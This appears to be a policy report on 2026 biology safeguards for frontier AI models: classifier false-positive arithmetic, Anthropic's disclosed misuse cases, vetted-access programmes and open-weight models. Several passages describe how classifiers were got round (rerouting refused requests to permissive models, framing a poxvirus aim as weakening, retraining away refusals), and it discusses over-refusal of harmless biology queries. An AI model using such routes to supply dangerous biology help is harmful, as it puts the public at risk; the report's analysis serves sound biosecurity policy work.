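Anthropic defended its decision to accept a broad filter, saying the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months while it made the filter more precise. The model was unavailable for part of that time anyway. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* records that Anthropic suspended access on 12 June after a US export-control directive, and Anthropic's *Newsroom* records that Fable returned globally on 1 July.

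Users complained about false alarms. The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* quotes one user who joked that Fable "still refuses to answer how babies are made". Some false alarms stopped users' work partway through a task.

On 7 August Anthropic announced a more precise filter. It had rewritten the classifier's rules over several weeks, describing harmless uses in more detail and asking experts inside and outside the company for comments. It then retrained the classifier on new data. People could now use Fable to interpret laboratory results, understand symptoms and study biology with far fewer interruptions, and doctors and nurses could get more help with clinical work. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked. Anthropic said Fable was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development.

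Anthropic put the improvement at about 85% but described that figure in two ways. In August it said that biology-related fallbacks had fallen by about 85% across its products. In September it said that the filters fired 85% less often on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. The September description could be true even if the filters blocked as many working scientists as before, and that seems to be roughly what happened for life sciences research and development, where requests still went to Opus.

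Anthropic also gave no baseline for the percentage. It didn't publish the classifier's false-positive rate (the share of harmless biology requests it flags) or its miss rate (the share of harmful requests that get through), either before or after the change. It said only that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. The June system card has a section on how well the cybersecurity filters resist attack, but no comparable section on the accuracy of the biology classifier. Anthropic may have good reason to keep detailed miss rates private, because they could show attackers where the filter is weakest. An overall false-positive rate seems less useful to attackers, and researchers could use it to judge how much the safeguard disrupts their work.

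Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November with strong biology safeguards still in place, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Scientists whose work is affected by these safeguards can apply for vetted access. For everyone else using Claude's apps, flagged biology queries go to Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

Published scores suggest why Anthropic doesn't use Opus 5.5, the newer Opus model it recommends for most everyday work, as the fallback. On a protein-design test, Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% without its safeguards, against 85.1% for Mythos 5.2. Sending flagged requests to an unfiltered Opus 5.5 would therefore give users most of the ability that the filter is meant to withhold. As ordinary models improve, a company that relies on fallbacks has to send blocked users to an ever older model or put stronger filters on the newer ones.

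### Why most flagged queries are harmless

Even a very accurate filter flags mostly harmless queries when harmful ones are rare. Suppose, using numbers invented for easy arithmetic, that users send 1,000,000 biology queries, of which 10 are harmful. A classifier that catches 99% of the harmful queries and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag about 10 harmful queries and 10,000 harmless ones.

- Harmful queries caught: 99% of 10, or about 10.
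- Harmless queries flagged: 1% of 999,990, or about 10,000.

Only about one flagged query in a thousand is harmful. Making the classifier catch every harmful query would hardly change that ratio, because it already catches nearly all of them. Cutting the false-positive rate by 85%, however, would reduce the number of harmless queries flagged to about 1,500 and raise the ratio to about one in 150.

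The company therefore can't treat a flag as proof of bad intent. If each flagged query came from a different person, banning everyone flagged would mean banning about a thousand innocent people for every person who had asked something harmful. A fallback is better than a ban here because it harms an innocent user much less. Before it bans anyone, the company needs other evidence, such as what else the person has asked and where they seem to work.

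The average false-alarm rate of 1% is misleading for researchers. If each query carried the same independent risk, someone who sent 100 queries during a project would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. But the risk varies, because a false alarm is most likely when a harmless question resembles a dangerous one. People who study viruses and poisons, including those who develop vaccines and antidotes, are therefore affected most, while a history student may never see a fallback.

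Whether 10,000 false alarms are too many depends on how much harm a missed query could do. If one missed query might contribute to a pandemic, a great deal of inconvenience is worth accepting, which was essentially Anthropic's argument in June. But false alarms also do more serious harm. They slow medical research and lead some scientists to switch to models with weaker filters, where their requests may get less scrutiny.

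The 99% in the example is also a rate per query, not per person, so a determined person can try again after a refusal and may eventually get an answer. But each attempt leaves investigators another trace, if the company keeps records and can link all the attempts to the same user.

### The cases Anthropic found

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases of biological research that the company considered potential misuse, none of which involved Fable or Mythos. The report covers activity between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic says that, to its knowledge, it is the first company to publish such evidence from its own platform.

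| Subject of the research | Who used Claude | Model named | What the filter did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a mosquito-borne virus more harmful | A platform serving dozens of life scientists, some with military links | None | Blocked work on a grant application |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | A researcher at a credible institution | Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 | Blocked such work on stronger models, so the researcher used weak ones |
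| How poxviruses resist immune defences | One customer of an account reseller | Opus 5 | Did not block it |
| Venom components as possible medicines | A researcher in a state-supported programme | None | Largely did not block it |
| Computer redesign of toxins | A researcher in a national programme | None | Largely did not block it |

In May, the classifier stopped someone from using Claude to write a grant application for gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it a new or stronger property. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave researchers covert access to American models from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service.

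Anthropic banned the accounts and told government authorities and the other AI companies affected. The platform's operator returned within days. Its developer then changed the service so that biology requests Claude was likely to refuse went to other companies' more permissive models. This is displacement, the movement of users from a restricted tool to an unrestricted one. The virus research also continued, and Claude later helped edit its written results.

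The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The filters on Anthropic's stronger models blocked this kind of work, which left the researcher with two of its weakest models. Anthropic judged that these models had mostly given clerical help with analysing data and planning studies. The filters seem to have limited the help without stopping the project, which had its own scientists and probably its own virus samples.

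Opus 5, a much stronger model, drafted the whole poxvirus grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental plan. The classifier allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. But knowing which genes help a virus resist the immune system is useful for strengthening that ability as well as removing it.

The classifier didn't block the venom and toxin projects because Anthropic had designed it to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and these were trained scientists working on new molecules, largely for medical purposes. Some of the same methods could produce either a painkiller or a paralysing agent. The toxin researcher asked Claude to keep the identity of some materials vague in official progress reports, which looks suspicious but could also reflect ordinary secrecy about unpublished work.

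Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these scientists intended harm. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that uncertainty about their aims was one reason it withheld their names. In Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*, Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, calls the problem "an incredibly nuanced situation". Even the researchers may not know what their work is for. Most of the thousands of people who worked in Biopreparat, the Soviet bioweapons programme, believed that their research was basic or defensive.

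These headlines and Ortutay's (2026), *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, make the filters sound more successful than they were. In three of the five cases, the classifier let most or all of the work through, and Anthropic later responded by banning accounts. Anthropic said it banned the venom and toxin researchers because they had used Claude from an unsupported region. A scientist doing the same work in a supported country might have kept their account.

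The cases are weak evidence that Claude has brought anyone closer to a weapon, and Anthropic doesn't present them as evidence of that. They are better evidence that scientists at state institutions want American models badly enough to hide where they are. But when Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, most of the roughly 35 research efforts it found were ordinary civilian science. Outsiders can't check the company's reading of any case, because it withheld the names, countries and most of the technical details. It also used the cases to argue for vetted access, which it was already building.

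### What one company can see of a user

An AI company can see much that a government can't. It has the requests and the answers, and it can often tell from uploaded documents who funds a project and where the work will take place. It can also compare accounts that share payment details or internet connections. The toxin researcher gave Claude details that they hid from the official readers of their progress reports. In the platform case, Anthropic could follow the effort to reroute blocked requests partly because the developer had used Claude to write much of the code.

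A company can see which account sent a message but may not know who wrote it. The account that produced the poxvirus application belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. A reviewer would have found many people's projects mixed together. One person can also spread a project across several accounts or companies, so that no company sees enough of it to worry.

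A company also can't see what happens outside its service. When the platform sent refused requests to a competitor, Anthropic couldn't tell from its own records how the competitor's model responded. It doesn't know whether a user has ordered DNA, has access to a laboratory or has carried out the experiment Claude helped plan. It can ask other companies and the authorities, but they have to be willing to share.

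Privacy agreements further limit what the AI company can see. Some businesses pay for zero data retention, which means the company doesn't keep their requests or the model's answers. The platform in the virus case used such a service to hide its content. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it required 30 days of retention for all traffic on models of that class, so that it could investigate attacks spread across many requests. Staff can look at the data only for safety purposes, and the company logs each time they do.

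Business customers objected, and Anthropic has since compromised. Under a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, customers will store the data on their own cloud infrastructure, where automated monitoring can still check it. By default, the customer's staff will do any human review. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 with zero data retention. This exception seems to conflict with the September threat report, which calls data retention necessary for safe access to frontier biology. Large, established businesses may be low-risk customers, but the exception depends on Anthropic knowing who is actually sending requests through their accounts.

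### The case for acting alone

A company can act much faster alone than a group can. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a broad biology filter and replaced it with a more precise one within two months, without waiting for a rival or a legislature to agree. Speed matters when new models appear every few months, because a rule based on one model's abilities may be out of date before it takes effect.

The developer also knows its model better than anyone else. It can test a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, which outsiders can do only by invitation, and it can watch how people use the model after release. If its investigators find a new kind of misuse, it can add that misuse to the classifier's rules. A regulator would first have to learn about the problem and then persuade or compel someone to fix it.

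Anthropic can enforce these decisions because Fable runs on computers that it or its cloud partners operate. A new filter can reach users without their having to install anything. Nobody can impose a filter on copies of an open-weight model that other people have already downloaded.

People can defeat filters, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent this completely. Its stated goal is to make attacks take enough time and resources that it can detect them before anyone uses them on a large scale. That is a sensible goal for novices and small groups. But the June system card acknowledges that a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of accessing the model's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the model. Anthropic added that it didn't think such states were making this a priority.

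Filtering also raises the question of who should decide what counts as too dangerous. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Ortutay that AI companies are making value judgements for society "without any kind of democratic or deliberative oversight". With the Fable filter, for example, Anthropic alone measured the risk and decided how much medical research to obstruct to reduce it. The researchers affected had no say in the decision, which Anthropic made quickly partly because it did not have to consult them.

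Controlling a service doesn't guarantee that its safeguards are running, either. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month lapse that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report. A gap affecting contractors is probably less dangerous than the same gap on the public service, since the company has some idea who its contractors are. But Anthropic had built the filter, wanted it on and controlled it completely, and the public learned of the lapse only because the company chose to disclose it.

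## Restricted access for vetted researchers

Filters on dual-use biology get in the way of professional biologists more than anyone else. After Anthropic narrowed Fable's filter in August, a patient could ask it about a blood test, but a scientist designing a vaccine still got answers from an Opus model instead of Fable. OpenAI's standard safeguards can also create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work, as the company acknowledges on its help page, *Life Science Research Special Access Program*.

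Even better classifiers cannot always distinguish legitimate research from misuse, because a vaccine maker and an attacker may send the same request. Companies have therefore started to check the customer as well as the request. Under a trusted access scheme, a company gives vetted users capabilities that it withholds from the public.

Developers have granted small exemptions of this kind before. In 2025 Anthropic reported that it let some users past its classifiers after staff manually checked their organisation's legitimacy, compliance with company policy and information security. By late 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI had named programmes that scientists could apply to.

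### GPT-Rosalind, from application to revocation

Only organisations and laboratories can apply for GPT-Rosalind. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, an institution needs an Enterprise or Business agreement with OpenAI, and an authorised representative must describe the institution's research and how it would use the model. Laboratories at US universities can apply separately through the Rosalind Academic Plan, which can provide free seats. The head of the laboratory must apply, and approval doesn't extend to the rest of the university.

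According to its June system card, OpenAI then reviews whether the applicant has a legitimate mission in the life sciences or a related field, a credible use for the model, proper oversight of its research, and the ability to control access. Applicants outside government also go through business verification and compliance screening, which should catch fake companies. The card doesn't include the number of applications or rejections, so it's hard to tell how strict the checks are in practice.

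Approved customers must enforce some of the safeguards themselves. They must limit the model to staff with a legitimate need, guard against misuse by insiders and remove access for people who no longer need it. OpenAI tells administrators of large workspaces to leave the model off by default and turn it on for approved users. Customers may build internal tools with the model but can't offer it to outsiders through their own products. In principle, this rules out the kind of reselling that Anthropic found in its poxvirus case.

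OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 not to refuse sophisticated biology queries, but still to refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. Because the model has to detect malice before it can refuse, anyone who can present a dangerous project as an ordinary one could still get help.

OpenAI's flagship models have automated monitors that can block an unsafe answer in real time. As of June, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 had no such monitors. This choice is sensible because nearly every alarm would be false and would interrupt the work OpenAI built the model for. OpenAI still used classifiers to look for signs of misuse and could close an account, but by then the user might already have read a harmful answer.

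After granting access, OpenAI looks for activity that doesn't fit the customer's approved purpose. A company approved to work on cancer drugs would stand out if it began asking about growing viruses, even if each question seemed harmless. OpenAI can respond by asking for information, narrowing access, requiring the customer to fix a security problem or revoking access. How deeply OpenAI reviews activity depends on how the customer has set up the model and what information OpenAI can see.

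OpenAI calls trusted access the "primary safeguard" for GPT-Rosalind. The model's safety therefore depends partly on whether a drug company's IT department deletes the accounts of former employees. Fable's filter works the same way for every user, so Anthropic doesn't need to know much about who is using the model.

Since June, OpenAI has divided access to GPT-Rosalind into two tiers. Discovery uses the 5.5 model and covers everyday work such as reviewing literature, analysing data and planning experiments. Research is for frontier biology and adds the newer GPT-6 Rosalind Research. An organisation with Discovery access needs a further review before it can move to Research. OpenAI monitors Research users, who have the strongest model, less strictly than Discovery users.

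#### Rosalind Biodefense

OpenAI also uses vetted access to give defenders a head start. In *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, it offers to pay for access for developers building tools to prevent, detect or respond to outbreaks. One of the first such developers, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, checks whether DNA orders are dangerous and wanted to test GPT-Rosalind for analysing genetic sequences.

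Under a parallel scheme for public institutions, OpenAI extended access to selected US government and allied partners, and to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccines against epidemic diseases. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is using OpenAI's tools to help find treatments and vaccines. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to use GPT-Rosalind to screen altered enzymes faster, partly to characterise emerging biological threats.

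That last use shows why defensive research isn't necessarily safe. A laboratory that studies how a threat works in order to counter it may learn things an attacker would like to know. Defenders probably need more access than anyone else, but their projects are among the hardest to distinguish from offensive ones.

### Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program

Anthropic gives vetted users Mythos, the version of Fable with looser safeguards. In June, Anthropic planned to give selected researchers Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*.

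By September the plan had become the Life Sciences Verification Program, and Anthropic described it more cautiously. Participants would get Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for professional research and development, and all other safeguards would stay in place. A vetted biologist would therefore still face some biology safeguards and the filters on hacking. The first participants had already enrolled, and Anthropic said it would open the programme to more life scientists.

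The programme now covers a newer model. On its product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic invites life scientists to apply, but neither the page nor the September announcement states the criteria for approval, how long approval lasts or exactly which biology requests become available. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, the application form for a third OpenAI scheme, is more specific, listing approved uses, from vaccine development to supervised teaching, and the conditions a customer must accept.

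| Scheme | What users get | Who decides on access | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Access for Biology Research | OpenAI's mainline models for biology work | OpenAI | Approved uses only |
| Rosalind Discovery | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 for everyday research | OpenAI | Stricter monitoring than Research |
| Rosalind Research | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 and GPT-6 Rosalind for frontier research | OpenAI, after a further review | Internal use by approved staff |
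| Life Sciences Verification Program | Mythos 5.2 with safeguards for professional research | Anthropic, which built the scheme with the US government | Other safeguards stay on; 30 days of data retention by default |

#### The US government's part

Anthropic didn't design its programme alone, and the government had already limited its freedom to choose customers. ERP Today's *Anthropic's Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules* reports that the Commerce Department's June export-control directive applied only to foreign nationals' use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. The government was concerned about software rather than biology. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify security flaws.

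The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations on 26 June, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*. The export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 ended four days later, but Anthropic kept coordinating with the government over which other US and foreign Mythos partners could regain access.

The biology programme followed the same pattern. Anthropic developed it with the government, enrolled the first participants "in partnership with the US government", and limited Mythos 5.1 to US organisations at launch. It was still working with officials on when to admit others. The announcement doesn't identify the agency involved or explain whether officials could veto an applicant. Approving individual applicants would make the scheme close to a licence, whereas advising on the criteria would be a modest role. In either case, Anthropic had a strong reason to heed officials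 because it had just lost its best models for more than two weeks.

The government appears to be mainly a customer and tester for OpenAI. The company works with the American and British government bodies that test AI models, and gives some agencies access for public health and biodefence. Its published terms let it choose its customers.

### Insiders and stolen accounts

Vetting works better against strangers than against a trusted scientist who means harm. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001 came from Bruce Ivins, a senior researcher at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. Ivins died before prosecutors could charge him, and a scientific panel later found that the genetic evidence alone was inconclusive. But someone in his position would probably pass every check OpenAI describes, because their employer, mission and need for the model would all be genuine.

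Admitting more people to make access fairer also raises the risk of including someone who would misuse the model. If one scientist in 10,000 would do so, a programme with 100 users would have about a 1% chance of including such a person, and one with 20,000 users would have about an 86% chance. Nobody knows the real rate, and most malicious insiders would still fail in the laboratory.

OpenAI's lighter monitoring of Research customers therefore seems a little odd. The company learns more about an institution from the extra review, but perhaps not much about each person who works there. OpenAI may reasonably expect well-run institutions to supervise their own staff, but a laboratory manager won't notice a worrying series of questions to a model unless somebody reads the logs.

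OpenAI's scheme for mainline models includes some conventional security precautions. The application form includes questions about channels for reporting misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, background checks where appropriate, and a named person who watches for insider threats. Customers must also tell OpenAI within 24 hours if they suspect misuse or a break-in.

Twenty-four hours is a long time if someone has stolen an account. A thief with an ordinary Fable login is still subject to the biology filter, but a GPT-Rosalind-5.5 login gives access to a model that OpenAI trained to answer difficult biology questions, with nothing to block the answers in real time. Vetted accounts are therefore unusually valuable to steal, and a university laboratory where students come and go every few months may struggle to protect them.

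Records at least help investigators work out what a thief learned. Anthropic keeps Mythos data for 30 days by default, and its product page mentions a temporary exception for some cybersecurity customers but none for life scientists. Approval to use GPT-Rosalind doesn't automatically give OpenAI customers zero data retention, though they may have arranged it separately.

### Who gets left out

OpenAI's conditions suit a large drug company better than a laboratory with three staff. On the form for its mainline models, OpenAI asks how duties are separated among people with special privileges, which is hard to do with only three people. OpenAI also requires customers to cover its costs if a third party wins a claim over misuse of the customer's login details. Such a claim might put a small company out of business, while a large one can probably insure against it.

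Scientists without an institution have even fewer options. A retired professor or a member of a community laboratory can't show that a biology project fits an employer's mission. Caution is reasonable on safety grounds, since accidents might be more common in GovAI's grey zone of hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories. But the checks measure how well an organisation is run, which is only a rough guide to whether a particular scientist is careful. In September Anthropic said that Mythos would be open to vetted individuals as well as organisations, which could help if it applies to people working alone.

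The Rosalind Academic Plan removes the problem of cost for some university laboratories, but only in the United States. It doesn't include access for building the model into a laboratory's own software, and OpenAI's privacy terms for large customers don't automatically apply.

Where scientists work has also affected which Anthropic models they can use. Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) offered 10,000 free or discounted Claude seats to scientists around the world. A virologist in Kenya could apply for a seat, but it wouldn't have included Mythos 5.1, which was initially available only to US organisations. Anthropic's page for Mythos 5.2 doesn't list eligible countries, so it's unclear how much this has changed.

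Excluding foreign scientists harms biosecurity as well as fairness, because outbreaks often start far from the richest laboratories. OpenAI has gone further to include them by opening Rosalind Biodefense to qualified applicants globally and giving access to CEPI, which is based in Norway and was responding to an Ebola outbreak at the time.

Limiting access by nationality would also affect American laboratories, many of which employ foreign researchers. The June order applied to foreign nationals wherever they worked. A vetting scheme could record each user's nationality and so avoid another complete shutdown, but a laboratory might then have to deny some of its staff a tool their colleagues use every day.

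### Selling access and judging applicants

The companies that judge applicants have a financial reason to be lenient, especially with large drug makers. Every approval brings in revenue, and a prestigious customer helps sell the model to others.

Anthropic may also have a reason to be too strict, because it has started developing medicines itself. Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026) reported in September that the company had its own biology laboratory. Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026), published in October, described the company's own drug discovery programmes, including some for rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy. Anthropic also has research partnerships with six organisations, among them the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb.

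An applicant to the verification programme could be Anthropic's customer, partner or competitor. A small company working on muscular dystrophy might hesitate to describe its plans to a potential rival, and if Anthropic turned it down, it would wonder why. No public evidence shows that Anthropic has treated a rival unfairly or approved a risky customer for money. But an applicant cannot easily check this, and a bad decision could slow its research by months.

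Some of the remedies are fairly simple. A company could keep the staff who review applications separate from its drug programme, publish the number of applications it rejects and let someone outside the company hear appeals. OpenAI has instead reserved the right to suspend customers of its main scheme "in its sole discretion", without a refund.

### Who should decide

John Thickstun's objection about the lack of democratic oversight is stronger against trusted access than against filters. A filter applies the same rules to every user, whereas vetting determines which institutions can use the best research tools. A public body making such decisions usually has to publish its criteria, give reasons and allow appeals.

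Developers' knowledge of their own models is a good argument for letting them decide which abilities are dangerous, but a much weaker one for letting them decide which researchers to trust. OpenAI has no special insight into whether a laboratory in São Paulo handles viruses safely, and the laboratory's biosafety committee and funder probably know more.

Until there is a law, somebody has to decide who gets access. Gounder (2026), a physician, points out in *Anthropic report* that Anthropic acted voluntarily in the five cases it disclosed in September, and that no law would have forced it to. If Anthropic had given Mythos to everyone or to nobody, it would still have made a choice on society's behalf, and arguably a worse one.

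This argument justifies acting now, but it doesn't justify a company keeping its criteria private, and it becomes less convincing the longer the temporary arrangement lasts. The voluntary phase after Asilomar lasted little more than a year.

Letting a government decide wouldn't necessarily satisfy Thickstun. The June order led to a worldwide shutdown that cut off students and doctors over a software security problem. A government may also favour its own country's laboratories, as the US-only launch of Mythos 5.1 suggests. An agency is at least answerable to elected politicians, but if it agrees the criteria with a company in private, the affected researchers still have no say.

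### Letting someone else vouch for the scientist

*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes giving research institutions a formal role in vetting. The proposal, based on the "know your customer" checks that banks use to prevent money laundering, has three tiers. In the first, institutions vouch for the people who want to use biological AI tools. The aim is to rely less on inspecting the tools' outputs and more on verifying and monitoring users.

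Feldman and colleagues argue that filters are fundamentally unsuited to biology because nobody can reliably predict what a new biological sequence will do, so a filter that looks for known dangers may miss a new one. Their argument concerns tools for protein design and structure prediction. It is less persuasive for chatbots, because users often explain in plain language what they are trying to do.

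Vouching would let people who know the scientist make part of the decision. But it would do little about several of the cases that Anthropic found in September, because the scientists' institutions would presumably have vouched for them. An employer can confirm that a person is a real scientist with an approved project, but this doesn't help if the employer itself wants to do the dangerous research.

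Some banks have closed the accounts of charities and money-transfer businesses because checking them cost more than the accounts earned. An AI company could easily refuse access to small laboratories for the same reason, particularly if each one needed a separate investigation.

An independent vetting body could reduce that burden by checking a laboratory once and issuing a credential that several AI companies accept. GovAI's proposal to require biosafety certification for the riskiest models comes close to this. The body could check identity, training and laboratory safety, while each company decided which of its models' capabilities required a credential. The companies would still have to monitor use themselves, because only they have the logs.

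A body that sold no models and developed no drugs would have less reason to favour anyone. It could hear appeals and warn every participating company when it withdrew a credential. At present, a scientist who loses access at one company can apply to another, which may not know about the first decision.

A shared credential would make mistakes more serious, though. A wrongful refusal could shut a scientist out of every leading model, and a stolen credential might give a thief access to several. The body would also need to decide which foreign certificates to recognise, and the US government has already shown that it wants a say in that decision.

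## Open models, specialised biology tools and public data

Vetting users works only when a company runs the model itself and can refuse access. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, or weights, so people can run it on their own or rented computers without applying to use it. Universities and research institutes publish many biological design tools in the same way, often along with the training data.

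### Why nobody can recall a released model

A developer that regrets a release can take down its own copy, but not the copies other people have saved. *Global Risk Index*, a RAND Europe presentation on biological design tools (Zakaria, 2026), calls the spread of open tools irreversible for this reason. A company that runs its model as a service can correct mistakes after launch. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous biology questions rose by almost 30% within three months in 2026 because Google added a filter. If Gemini had been an open-weight model, the more permissive version would still be in circulation.

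Safeguards on a downloaded model depend on the user's cooperation. Someone with their own copy can run it without a safety classifier. Developers can also train the model to refuse harmful requests, but further training can reverse this, often cheaply. Scientists want the weights largely so they can retrain the model for their own research, so a developer can't easily allow useful changes while preventing harmful ones.

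Design tools also take much less computing power to train than the leading general-purpose models. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a 2026 survey by an organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that the largest biology-specific training runs use about a hundredth as much as the largest general-purpose ones. Withholding a tool's weights doesn't always stop others from reproducing it, since GPT-5.6 Sol could largely rebuild published tools from their papers.

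AI agents are also making design tools easier to use without expertise. The Frontier Model Forum's brief on this risk, *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), focuses on tools that help people design or alter biological material and leaves out many that only classify or check data.

### Where the 3% and 61.5% figures come from

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that only 3% of 375 biological tools had any safeguard, and that 61.5% of the top-performing tools with high misuse potential were fully open source. The two figures come from separate studies with very different samples.

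The 3% figure comes from Epoch AI's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, by Villalobos and Atanasov. It describes a 2025 collection of more than 360 models, chosen mainly for being recent and at the frontier of capability, size or scientific impact. Fewer than 3% of them, about ten models, had a safeguard. The definition of a safeguard was generous, since it included risk evaluations, which don't prevent misuse, as well as filtered training data, refusals and access controls.

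Epoch AI's larger 2026 survey covered 1,196 models released since September 2024 and counted risk evaluations separately from safeguards. It found documented safeguards on 3.2% of models, but more than half of those were leading general-purpose models. Among all other models, only 1.4% had any. Epoch AI used a language model to extract most of the data, then checked by hand every entry that reported a safeguard. It may therefore have missed some safeguards, but only a very large number of omissions would change the conclusion that they are rare.

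The 61.5% figure comes from the Global Risk Index, which RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published in September 2025. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) gives the index's sample as 1,107 tools from 76 countries, although Zakaria's later slides give 1,131. The researchers selected 57 state-of-the-art tools in eight categories, such as protein engineering and vaccine design, and scored each for its misuse-relevant capabilities and for its maturity and availability. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 tools were rated "Red" (high concern) and 15 "Amber" (needing case-by-case assessment). The other 29 needed no immediate action.

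The 61.5% figure represents eight of 13 tools, and reclassifying one would change it by almost eight percentage points. Availability also counted towards the rating, so an open tool was presumably more likely to be rated Red. More tellingly, the researchers found no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities and how accessible it was. Developers don't seem to have been keeping the more dangerous tools more private.

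The 3% figure is also easy to misread, because many of these tools do things like predicting whether a drug molecule will bind to a protein, and may not need a safeguard. The number of Red tools, out of 13, that have working safeguards would be more useful, but neither percentage measures that.

### How far open models trail the leading closed ones

The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones in general ability. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months on its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists other measurements, including gaps of about three months in October 2025 and six to seven months for cybersecurity in October 2026.

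The evidence on biology is less direct. SecureBio wrote in 2026 that closed models were ahead of open models by "around 4 months", but its paper on the same test, *BioTIER* (2026), cites Epoch AI's general index, so the figure probably does not measure biological ability. The gap in biology could be wider if open developers leave sensitive data out of training, or narrower if one trains a model specifically for biology.

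*Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026), a research newsletter, points out that the general figure relies on a generous definition of catching up, so the real gap may be longer. Interconnects, another newsletter, estimates that the gap has been roughly three to seven months since the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025. It cautions that these comparisons use simple, standardised set-ups instead of the software people normally use with the models.

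A gap of a few months still matters a lot, because closed models passed human experts on many biology tests some time ago. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 scored above human experts on every knowledge test SecureBio gave it. If open-weight models trail by four to seven months in biology too, they would have reached that level between August and November.

The difference in safeguards is much larger. SecureBio tested 52 models from ten developers on 398 questions that a public model should refuse. The most cautious closed model refused almost all of them, while the most cautious open-weight model refused fewer than half. Almost every model answered nearly all of a separate set of harmless questions, so the stricter developers weren't simply blocking all biology questions. But a refusal rate doesn't measure how useful the answers would be to an attacker, and some of the permissive models were old or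 small.

### What a delay of a few months is worth

If open models are four months behind, a company that restricts a dangerous ability delays public access to it by about four months. Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026, so an open-weight model of similar ability would arrive in early October with a four-month gap, or in early January 2027 with a seven-month gap. Once that model was out, Fable 5's filter would do little to stop anyone who could run it. But Anthropic would be filtering a newer model by then, so people without access would stay a few months behind the frontier.

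The value of the delay depends on what defenders do with it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a newly public ability creates a 1% chance of an attack each year until society is prepared for it. If defenders fix the weakness during a four-month delay, they avoid the whole risk. If they never fix it, the delay lowers the chance of an attack over ten years only from about 9.6% to 9.3%.

Some defences can be ready in a few months. If the company gives them early access to the restricted model, a DNA supplier might update its screening software, or a vaccine laboratory might use the model to prepare designs. Other defences, including the hardest of RAND's measures, take years, but a closed model can still provide early warning of the need for them. If a company finds a dangerous ability in June and tells the government, officials know that it may be freely available by autumn.

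SecureBio argues that even the strongest safeguards on closed models offer "little practical security" when capable, permissive open models are available. That seems right once an open model has matched the closed ones, but too pessimistic about the months before. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) predicts that shortages of good data will widen the gap between open and proprietary biology models, which would keep company restrictions effective for longer.

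### Leaving sensitive data out of training

A developer can try to make a model safe to release by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. The best-known example is Evo 2, a model of DNA that the nonprofit Arc Institute built with Stanford University and the chip designer Nvidia. It was trained on more than 128,000 genomes. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* reports that it can predict with 90% accuracy whether mutations in a gene linked to breast cancer are likely to cause disease. Its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. As a result, the model was poor at predicting how mutations affect human viruses.

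Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested whether the gap left by excluding some viral data from Evo 2's training would last. Further training could restore part of the missing knowledge. The improvement carried over to close relatives of the viruses in the new training data, but much less to distant ones. The model's internal representations also held some relevant information despite the exclusion.

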